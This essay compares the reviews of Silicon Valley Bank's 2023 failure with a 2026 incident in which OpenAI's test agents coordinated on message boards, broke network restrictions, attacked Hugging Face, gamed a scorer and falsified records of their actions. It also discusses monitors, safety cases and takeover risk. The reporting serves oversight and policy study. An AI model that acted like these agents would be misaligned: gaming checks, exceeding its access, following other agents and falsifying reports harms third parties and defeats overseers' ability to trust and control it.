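The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes a bank that grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. Managers and supervisors both seem to have assumed that loyalty would keep its technology-company customers from leaving, although nearly all their money was above the deposit insurance limit.

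Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, which cut the value of SVB's long-term bonds. Customers who were raising less money from investors also began to draw down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion in new capital.

Customers asked for $42 billion the next day, 2.7 times the bank's equity. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed the bank. In the 2008 run on Washington Mutual, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw money at about thirty-five times that daily rate on the first day.

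### Thirty-one open findings

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor. Fed staff reviewed the Fed's own supervision of the bank and published the result seven weeks after the failure. In the review's cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" but added that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

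The supervisors had certainly noticed problems. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* counts 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. A finding is a formal notice that a bank must fix something, and twelve of the 31 demanded immediate attention. A list in the full review shows when the Federal Reserve opened each of them. Grouped roughly by subject, they look like this:

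| Subject | Open findings | Oldest one opened |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems and data security | 13 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
| Everything else, including the board and internal audit | 11 | February 2021 |

Supervisors issued only one finding that dealt directly with interest-rate risk, the main cause of the bank's insolvency, and they issued it less than four months before the bank failed. Examiners had seen weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but had raised them only as advice.

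The six findings on liquidity were more timely, but they had little effect. Supervisors issued them sixteen months before the run, and all six were still open when it came. Supervisors had rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory in July 2021, and when they found the problems a few months later, some of them wondered whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon. In August 2022 they rated it satisfactory again. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its management and risk controls. The draft the review cites is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

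SVB's managers responded to bad results by changing the assumptions behind them, which was easier than reducing the risk. When the bank broke its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, they changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. When it failed its own liquidity tests later that year, they arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions.

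The officials who were supposed to check the supervisors did not catch the problem either. Fed staff in Washington grade the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision, and in 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong". The Fed's governors received a briefing on rising interest rates that cited SVB as an example of a large bank with significant risks, but only in mid-February 2023, less than a month before the bank failed.

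### How much did the 2018 loosening matter?

Dodd–Frank applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and left the Fed to decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 rule applied lighter standards to banks of SVB's size. The Fed had also raised its own threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years.

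The Fed's staff estimated that the old rules would have required SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to cover a period of heavy withdrawals, and that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. They also estimated that SVB would have had to count unrealised losses on the bonds it was holding for possible sale, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion. The old rules would also have brought forward SVB's first official stress test (a calculation of its losses in a severe hypothetical scenario), which was not due until 2024.

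The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that the higher requirements under the old rules may not have prevented SVB's failure, and a footnote adds that SVB might have managed its size to stay below the old thresholds. Most of its unrealised losses were on bonds classed as held to maturity, and even the old rules would not have counted those losses against its capital. The shortfall in easily sold assets is better evidence that the old rules might have helped, because supervisors could have acted on it.

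Staff also told the review's interviewers that, in the years after 2018, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, although no written policy required it. In one case they dropped an enforcement action against SVB over its computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. Scheduled hours of supervision at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found the conclusions about attitudes the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". That seems fair, since interviews after a disaster are a weak way to measure a change in attitudes when everyone involved has a reason to remember being under pressure.

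The reviewers acknowledged that dividing the blame among managers, rules, supervisors and bad luck is "quite difficult from a single event".

### The second verdict, in 2026

In June 2023 Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, called for an independent review. She later succeeded Barr and commissioned one from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by saying that internal staff did the first one quickly and with a limited scope, and that the passage of time allows a more objective view.

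Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced the first results in London on 18 September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reported that the Fed had not released the full document, so outsiders have only her summary of it. The two reviews compare as follows:

| | Fed staff, April 2023 | Starling, September 2026 |
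|---|---|---|
| Were supervisors too slow? | Yes | Yes, they knew or should have known of the dangers by March 2022 |
| Why? | A search for consensus, unclear authority and pressure to gather more proof | A long-standing fear of acting without certainty, and unclear authority |
| Did the 2018–19 changes contribute? | Yes, through weaker rules and less assertive supervision | They did not cause the delays |
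| Did social media matter? | It fuelled the run | It did not trigger the run, and there is no evidence that it sped it up |

The new review does add new data on social media. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 96% of the social media discussion of the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable. If the analysts counted only public posts, they would have missed private messages among investors and company founders, who had good reason to warn each other quietly.

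Bowman reportedly found that the 2018 changes did not delay supervisors. Some evidence supports her, since Randal Quarles, who had overseen the loosening as vice chair for supervision, left that post in October 2021, before the worst of the problems became apparent. However, the inspector general, who answered to neither Barr nor Bowman, had listed the revised framework among the reasons supervision did not keep up with SVB's growth, along with too few examiners and too little experience of large banks. Even if Bowman is right, her finding does not affect the separate estimate that the old rules would have exposed a 9% shortfall in liquid assets.

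Everyone in charge of the reviews had something at stake. Barr had been vice chair for the eight months before SVB failed and wanted tighter rules. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators pointed out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes and alleged that Starling was closely connected to Quarles. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Fed's inspector general to consider whether a new review was government waste, since there had already been at least three. Stephen Scott, who leads the Starling review, said its focus was "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

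The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) examined SVB's auditor, KPMG. It reported that, hours before the run, KPMG had signed a letter for SVB's emergency fundraising that relied on outdated financial data. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argued that inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises deserved the blame that the first review had placed on the 2018 law.

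More than three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed, investigators agree that it was badly run and that its supervisors were slow. Few bank failures are better documented, yet investigators still disagree about whether looser rules helped cause this one, which is what a legislator would most want to know. The Swiss argument over Credit Suisse has lasted just as long.

### Do banks learn?

An inquiry can be right and still change nothing. Three studies approach the question through what happened to banks afterwards.

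*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) examines whether banks learn from their own bad experiences. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed soon afterwards. Bank shares fell sharply. The paper studies 347 American banks that lived through this crisis and were still operating when the next one began. It uses regressions to test whether the fall in a bank's shares in 1998 predicted its share returns between July 2007 and December 2008, allowing for differences such as size and leverage.

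The banks that suffered most in 1998 did worse than others in the later crisis, whereas they should have done relatively well if they had learned from the experience. For each additional percentage point that a bank's shares had lost in 1998, they lost about two-thirds of a point more per year in the later crisis. A bank whose shares had fallen 30% in 1998 would typically do between six and seven points a year worse than an otherwise similar bank whose shares had fallen 20%. Banks that did badly in 1998 were also more likely to fail.

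The result held whether or not the same chief executive was in charge during both crises. The banks that suffered twice tended to have grown faster, borrowed more and relied more on short-term funding, so the most likely explanation is that they kept the same business model after the first crisis. Their managers were not necessarily foolish, since a risky model may earn enough in good years to satisfy shareholders, who bear only part of the losses in bad ones. The study could not include banks that disappeared between the two crises, some of which may have learned by being taken over. The result still casts some doubt on the assumption that banks learn from crises they survive, because these banks' managers had strong evidence of the risks in their own accounts only nine years earlier.

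Kim and Miner (2007) found more encouraging evidence in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*. They modelled the yearly risk of failure for American commercial banks through the 1980s and 1990s. They tested whether a bank's risk fell as it was exposed to more failures among other banks, and to more near-failures, in which a bank came close to collapse but recovered. Both kinds of exposure were associated with better survival, although the benefit depended on where the trouble had occurred.

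Near-failures may be useful because an observer can see both what went wrong and what fixed it. But when many banks in an area fail, the survivors might do better without having learned anything, because they pick up the failed banks' customers and supervisors usually become stricter. Statistical controls can only partly separate these effects from learning. The period also offered an unusual amount to learn from, since more than 1,600 insured American banks failed or needed assistance between 1980 and 1994.

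A third study tested whether regulators' accumulated lessons make banks safer. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness*, used data on over 3,000 banks in 86 countries, along with the IMF and World Bank's assessments of how well each country complied with the Core Principles. The economists measured each bank's soundness by its Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

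A bank that earns an average of 1% on its assets, has capital equal to 9% of its assets and has returns with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of 5. Its returns would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. If the principles work, banks in countries that follow them should have higher scores.

The economists found no robust relationship between bank soundness and compliance with the principles, either overall or with any individual part. Compliance did not predict the soundness of whole banking systems either. One possible explanation is that assessors can see laws and procedures more easily than they can see whether officials use them. San Francisco's examiners, for example, had written 31 findings. Countries with weak banks may also try harder to comply, which would hide a benefit. The study therefore doesn't support the idea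 that banks become safer as regulators adopt better standards, but it doesn't show that the principles are useless.

### Why the rules weaken again

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2012) argues that financial regulation tightens after a crisis and then weakens for political reasons, a pattern he calls the "regulatory sine curve". A crisis makes voters angry, and politicians who want their support can briefly overcome the financial industry's resistance. Once the anger fades, voters have little reason to follow bank regulation because each has only a small stake in it, while the banks have a large stake and permanent lobbyists. The banks win delays, exemptions and smaller enforcement budgets until the next crisis starts the process again.

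Roberta Romano (2005), another legal scholar, thinks the trouble starts earlier. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, she studied the law that Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Researchers had already studied the effects of several of its main requirements, such as whether fully independent audit committees improve a company's performance. Most of those studies had found little or no benefit, and Congress paid them almost no attention. In later work she argued more generally that legislators in a crisis know little about its causes and have to act fast, so they adopt proposals already drafted for other reasons. She argued that the resulting mistakes are hard to undo because Congress seldom returns to a subject once the pressure has gone. She recommends that crisis laws expire after a few years unless legislators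 vote to renew them.

Coffee replied that an expiry date would suit the industry, because the renewal vote would come when voters had stopped paying attention and lobbyists would only have to block renewal. He thinks a flawed law passed in a crisis is often the only one available, and that agencies can correct its mistakes when they write the detailed rules. Romano can answer that the same lobbyists also press the agencies, with even fewer voters watching.

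Romano and Coffee can each find support in the history of SVB. Congress passed Dodd–Frank in 2010, before its commission had reported, and set the threshold for stricter treatment at $50 billion. Many people came to think this was too low, including Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors, who had by then become a director of Signature Bank. Romano would expect a hasty law to contain a badly chosen number. But Congress raised the threshold after only eight years, which suggests that such laws are easier to undo than she feared. Congress also went much further than correcting the number, and two of the banks that benefited, SVB and Signature, failed within five years, much as Coffee's theory would predict.

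Romano's remedy needs time to gather evidence and revise the law, so it assumes that early mistakes are survivable, which may not hold for a technology that could fail terminally. Coffee argues that only a crisis gives reformers enough power to act. If he is right, a government would tend to regulate such a technology seriously only after the country had survived a disaster large enough to frighten voters.

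### The loosening of 2025–26

Bank regulation should have tightened after the failures of 2023, but it barely did. American regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks that July, but never put them into force after heavy opposition from the industry. In November 2025 they relaxed a leverage rule for the largest banks. They expected the change to reduce required capital by less than 2% for the banking groups as a whole, and by more than a quarter for their main deposit-taking subsidiaries.

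Supervision is changing as well. ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bowman had sharply cut the Fed's supervisory staff and told the remaining staff to focus on core financial risks. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* explains that, under new operating principles, supervisors may take enforcement action over unsafe practices only if they believe the practices create "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to a bank's finances. The FDIC and another federal regulator have adopted a similar rule. In Warren's reading, examiners could previously act if harm was plausible, but that rule requires it to be likely.

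The SVB findings support part of this. Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and data, and one concerned interest rates. Examiners who had concentrated on financial risk might have pressed harder on the risk that caused the bank to fail. In response to the new review, Bowman has also had examiners' unresolved concerns sent to senior officials every month. That practice might have shortened the seven months that supervisors spent on their agreement with SVB.

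The higher standard of proof is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Both reviews found that supervisors waited because they wanted to be certain, and a higher standard gives hesitant officials another respectable reason to wait. In March 2022, when Starling thinks they should have acted, SVB was profitable, its ratings were satisfactory, and interest rates had only just begun to rise. An examiner would have found it very difficult to show the abnormal probability of abnormal harm that the standard requires.

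It is too early to say what the loosening will do to banks, and some of it may be harmless, but it shows how quickly rules can be relaxed after a crisis. Congress repealed the main provisions of Glass–Steagall after 66 years and loosened Dodd–Frank after eight, in 2018. Regulators were relaxing capital rules again less than three years after SVB failed.

### What the lessons cost

Finance does learn from failure, and deposit insurance is the best example. It has largely ended runs by ordinary savers in the United States. Nine insured banks failed in 1934, the year federal insurance began, compared with roughly 4,000 banks that closed in 1933. Some of that improvement came about because the weakest banks had already closed and the government had put new capital into many of the rest.

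However, the lesson took a long time to learn. The United States had major banking panics in 1873, 1893 and 1907 before the collapse of the early 1930s. After 1907 eight states set up deposit insurance schemes, and all eight had broken down by 1930, largely because each covered too few banks, and their borrowers were too similar. Even with sixty years of experience to draw on, Congress insured only small deposits, and the depositors who ran in 2023 were those with large ones.

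Supervisors have learned more slowly about their own behaviour. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its work from before the financial crisis. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and that seeking consensus weakened their conclusions. In 2023 the Fed's staff described much the same habits at the San Francisco Fed, and acknowledged that many of the issues "are not new and echo similar issues raised in earlier reviews". Starling has now found the same problems.

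Banking therefore shows that institutions can learn from failure, given dozens or hundreds of cases and several decades, and that they can forget the lessons within a few years. The clearest improvements came after failures had repeated often enough for people to compare them. A single failure can leave investigators disagreeing about its cause even when it is well documented, as SVB's was. Investigators of an AI incident will have fewer cases to compare, and if the next failure could be terminal, they cannot wait for more failures to resolve their disagreements.

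## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and what small AI failures can teach

Several teams have closely investigated one failure at a frontier AI developer. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The breach did little harm, so everyone was still there to investigate it. OpenAI rewrote several of its rules afterwards, much as regulators do after a bank fails, and a second incident in September tested the new rules.

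### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measure how well models can attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but it had left out many of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, to see everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks began exchanging messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

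| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes an internal service, and the security team opens an investigation |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up a new message board |
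| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it publicly discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

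OpenAI had a good chance to prevent the breach in the first week of July. Its security team closed a security hole and rebuilt the crashed service, which also wiped the agents' message board. But the people in charge did not know the board existed, so they let the tests resume, and the agents had a new board within about a day. As at Silicon Valley Bank, some staff had seen the danger well before anyone with authority acted on it.

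Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's published summary concedes early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says they "could" have, which does not admit a mistake.

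### What the investigators found

OpenAI, which had outside advisers check its understanding of the events, blamed four habits in its models: cheating to earn higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. One agent recognised that attacking a real company went beyond its instructions and paused, but it carried on when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. Some other agents refused to take part.

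Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of frontier models, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

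The agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers. Some agents also practised falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

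The two accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the scorer than about answer keys. The difference affects the remedy. A developer can deal with stolen answers by locking them away, but if agents attack because they expect somebody to check how they got their results, stricter checks could lead to more ambitious deception unless the checks can catch it.

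### An investigation by invitation

The three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. The company first offered two days, at the end of July, and then invited them back twice in August. The extra time changed the result. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators discovered the efforts to falsify records only on the second-to-last day.

OpenAI gave them a great deal of material, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning intact. They spoke to nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, but accepted no payment. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and most of the later attack on its own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. None covered how the behaviour arose in training, how well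 the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would fix the problem.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal, and they reported that it had not.

The investigators also faced limits that did not come from OpenAI's terms. A single transcript could run to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so this was like a bank-failure inquiry asking the bank's former employees to summarise its files. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out, and they noticed that it often sided with the agent whose transcript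 it was reading.

Wijk and colleagues are frank about another pressure. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector general who reviews a failed bank's supervision does not depend on an invitation:

| | Inspector general after a costly bank failure | METR and Redwood in 2026 |
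|---|---|---|
| What starts the inquiry | An estimated loss above $50 million | OpenAI's invitation |
| Who decides the questions | Congress, by statute | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Access to records | A legal right to the supervisor's records | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Remedies | The inspector recommends changes where appropriate | Outside the agreed scope |

Pecora and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could also compel people to testify, while METR could only ask.

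METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that outside researchers trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asked that investigators get the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and that the law require this if companies will not grant it.

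Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the American government to be able to send investigators into an AI developer after an incident. He would use outside evaluators such as METR, because the government lacks the expertise and because he thinks officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. A government mandate could also let the evaluators be less friendly to the companies they investigate. Leicht would prefer a law, perhaps based on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time. He would therefore start with phone calls from the White House, though he accepts that this is an objectionable way to govern.

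Phone calls might get investigators access quickly. But officials could decline to call because they would rather not know what happened, or call too often because they have a grudge against one company. A duty that applies automatically, like the inspector general's, avoids both problems, but it needs a clear trigger, and AI has no insurance fund whose losses could provide one.

### What OpenAI changed

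OpenAI responded very quickly by the standards of bank regulation. It published its account on 26 August, five weeks after it discovered the agents' role. By then it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which models earn rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release and had locked away the model behind most of the attack. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

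It also introduced new rules and training:

- Automated monitors must now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, in all training and testing where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, use tools. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but had not run them on these tests.
- The monitors send urgent alerts to staff. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
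- Clearer rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- New training exercises reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different incident, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from this one. Using a measurement also built after the breach, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT.

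MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI first treated the breach primarily as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. By 25 September, OpenAI had reviewed past activity and notified dozens of outside organisations, and a month later it had notified more than a hundred. Hugging Face was the most severe case it had identified.

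### The escape of 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published its account, another agent reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays the company's description. During a training run, the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it looked for the answer in a stored copy of the public test it thought the task came from. When that failed too, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to query an outside chatbot.

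No outside company's systems were broken into this time. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes. In the earlier episode, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that exposed the agents. The designers had not used this new event to build the monitors, so its detection is much better evidence that the monitors work than the calculation about July.

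OpenAI did less well at stopping the agent. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it needed to stop. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm for the most severe alerts. Either OpenAI did not rank unauthorised internet access among the most severe, two months after the Hugging Face breach, or its staff did not follow the rule. Either would be a serious weakness, and an investigator with a right to the records could find out which happened.

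The agent attempted to escape even though OpenAI reported that its training already penalised this kind of escape correctly. Penalties therefore cannot replace containment while training is still going on. The attempt doesn't prove that the penalty was useless, because this kind of training works by letting a model act and then correcting it.

OpenAI abandoned that model and paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told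 METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The monitoring repair most needs an independent check, because monitoring was the part of the response that worked best in September.

### Reporting incidents that did little harm

Regulators can learn from near misses only if someone reports them. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report incidents to the state's emergency services office. In the European Union, companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must report incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, to national authorities.

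| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 15 days |
| California | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days |
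| California | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
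| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU code must also update unresolved reports at least every four weeks.

Most of these definitions require serious harm, so most near misses fall outside them. The Hugging Face breach could meet California's definition only through the clause on deception. The agents involved did falsify records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that amounted to deceiving OpenAI or showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code fits better because it mentions cyberattacks, but its duties concern models that companies offer in the EU, and the model that led the attack was internal.

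Smaller incidents are even easier to miss. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the events closely resembled the start of the Hugging Face attack. Some OpenAI employees had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breach or serious harm. A near-miss system should collect incidents like this one, which could have warned other developers.

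OpenAI has since begun to report such incidents voluntarily. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new framework in September. Voluntary reports are useful, but a company that publishes more of them looks worse than a rival that publishes none.

A legal duty to report could instead depend on which safeguard failed. Developers increasingly write safety cases, arguments that a system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. OpenAI's safety case for the September run relied on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. A rule requiring developers to report any such failed assumption would have covered that incident even if the agent had done nothing with its access. Companies might respond by writing vaguer assumptions, so a regulator would have to set some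 of them itself.

California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but other developers could not learn much from the summaries alone. The banks in Kim and Miner's study, by contrast, seem to have learned from one another's near-failures.

### One try, or many chances to learn?

Better reporting would do little to prevent a terminal failure if small failures could not teach anyone how to avoid one. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, thinks small failures can teach this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, but argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could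 take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His argument has three premises: AI is improving faster because it now helps to build its successors, more capable models could behave as badly as the ones in July did, and today's models are similar enough to future ones to be worth studying. Because of this similarity, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the danger. He also says that Anthropic, the OpenAI rival he heads, has had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

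Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disputes the third premise. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that an AI system above some level of ability would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to get their safety methods right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that capable. They could develop those methods only on weaker systems, which he argues might mislead them for several reasons. Some problems may appear only once a system could overpower people. A system that understood its situation might behave well until then. Abilities might also increase so quickly that many safety methods stop working at once.

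Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and they have lost probes even though they understood how every part worked. Developers train AI models instead of designing them part by part, so they understand their models far less well than engineers understand a probe.

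Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in 2022. He agreed that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a lot beforehand. Researchers can run many experiments on weaker systems and deliberately create small versions of the worst problems. For example, they could study how a model learns to deceive its trainers long before any model is dangerous. Christiano thought the lack of retries was mainly a problem for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve the problems it finds in weak systems before it builds a strong one.

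The July breach supports Yudkowsky on both points. Agents were leaving messages for one another in May, and OpenAI could later trace how the behaviour had grown during training, so the weaker failures did give information about the larger one. OpenAI nevertheless kept running its tests. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that would try to hide from people, and the agents in July made little effort to do so.

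Cotra takes a position between the two. She was astonished by what the breach revealed, so she clearly thinks people can learn from small failures, but she doubts the lessons will stay this clear, because later swarms might hide their tracks from human investigators as well as from automated scorers. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that this could grow into a takeover as the company hands them more of its work. Some readers of her essay wondered how a takeover could follow so soon, and one suggested that the agents had just been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That would explain the breach, but it would not make more capable agents any safer.

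Developers could collect evidence to help settle the dispute. Suppose a company finds a way to make its current models stop when a task is impossible. Before training a more capable model, the company could write down how often it expects that model to misbehave if the method is left unchanged. Outside testers could then check the prediction in situations the company had not seen. Christiano's view would become more plausible if such predictions held through several generations of models, and Yudkowsky's would become more plausible if the methods kept failing in ways nobody had predicted.

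Researchers could also test whether they would notice deception. One team could train a model to behave well only when its input suggests that it is being watched, and another team could try to pick it out from a group of ordinary models. If the second team often failed, good behaviour in weaker systems would be poor evidence of safety. Researchers could also use incident reports to count how many serious failures in new models had already appeared in milder form in older ones.

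This evidence could damage Christiano's case more than confirm it. A safety method that fails when models become slightly more capable will probably fail when they become much more capable. But if the method works every time, Yudkowsky can answer that none of the tested models could have overpowered its developers, and that nobody can safely test one that could. The value of a good record depends on how closely the last tested model resembles the first dangerous one. The two may be very similar if abilities grow in small steps, but a sudden jump would leave developers relying on methods tested only on much weaker systems.

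## Stress tests and resident examiners

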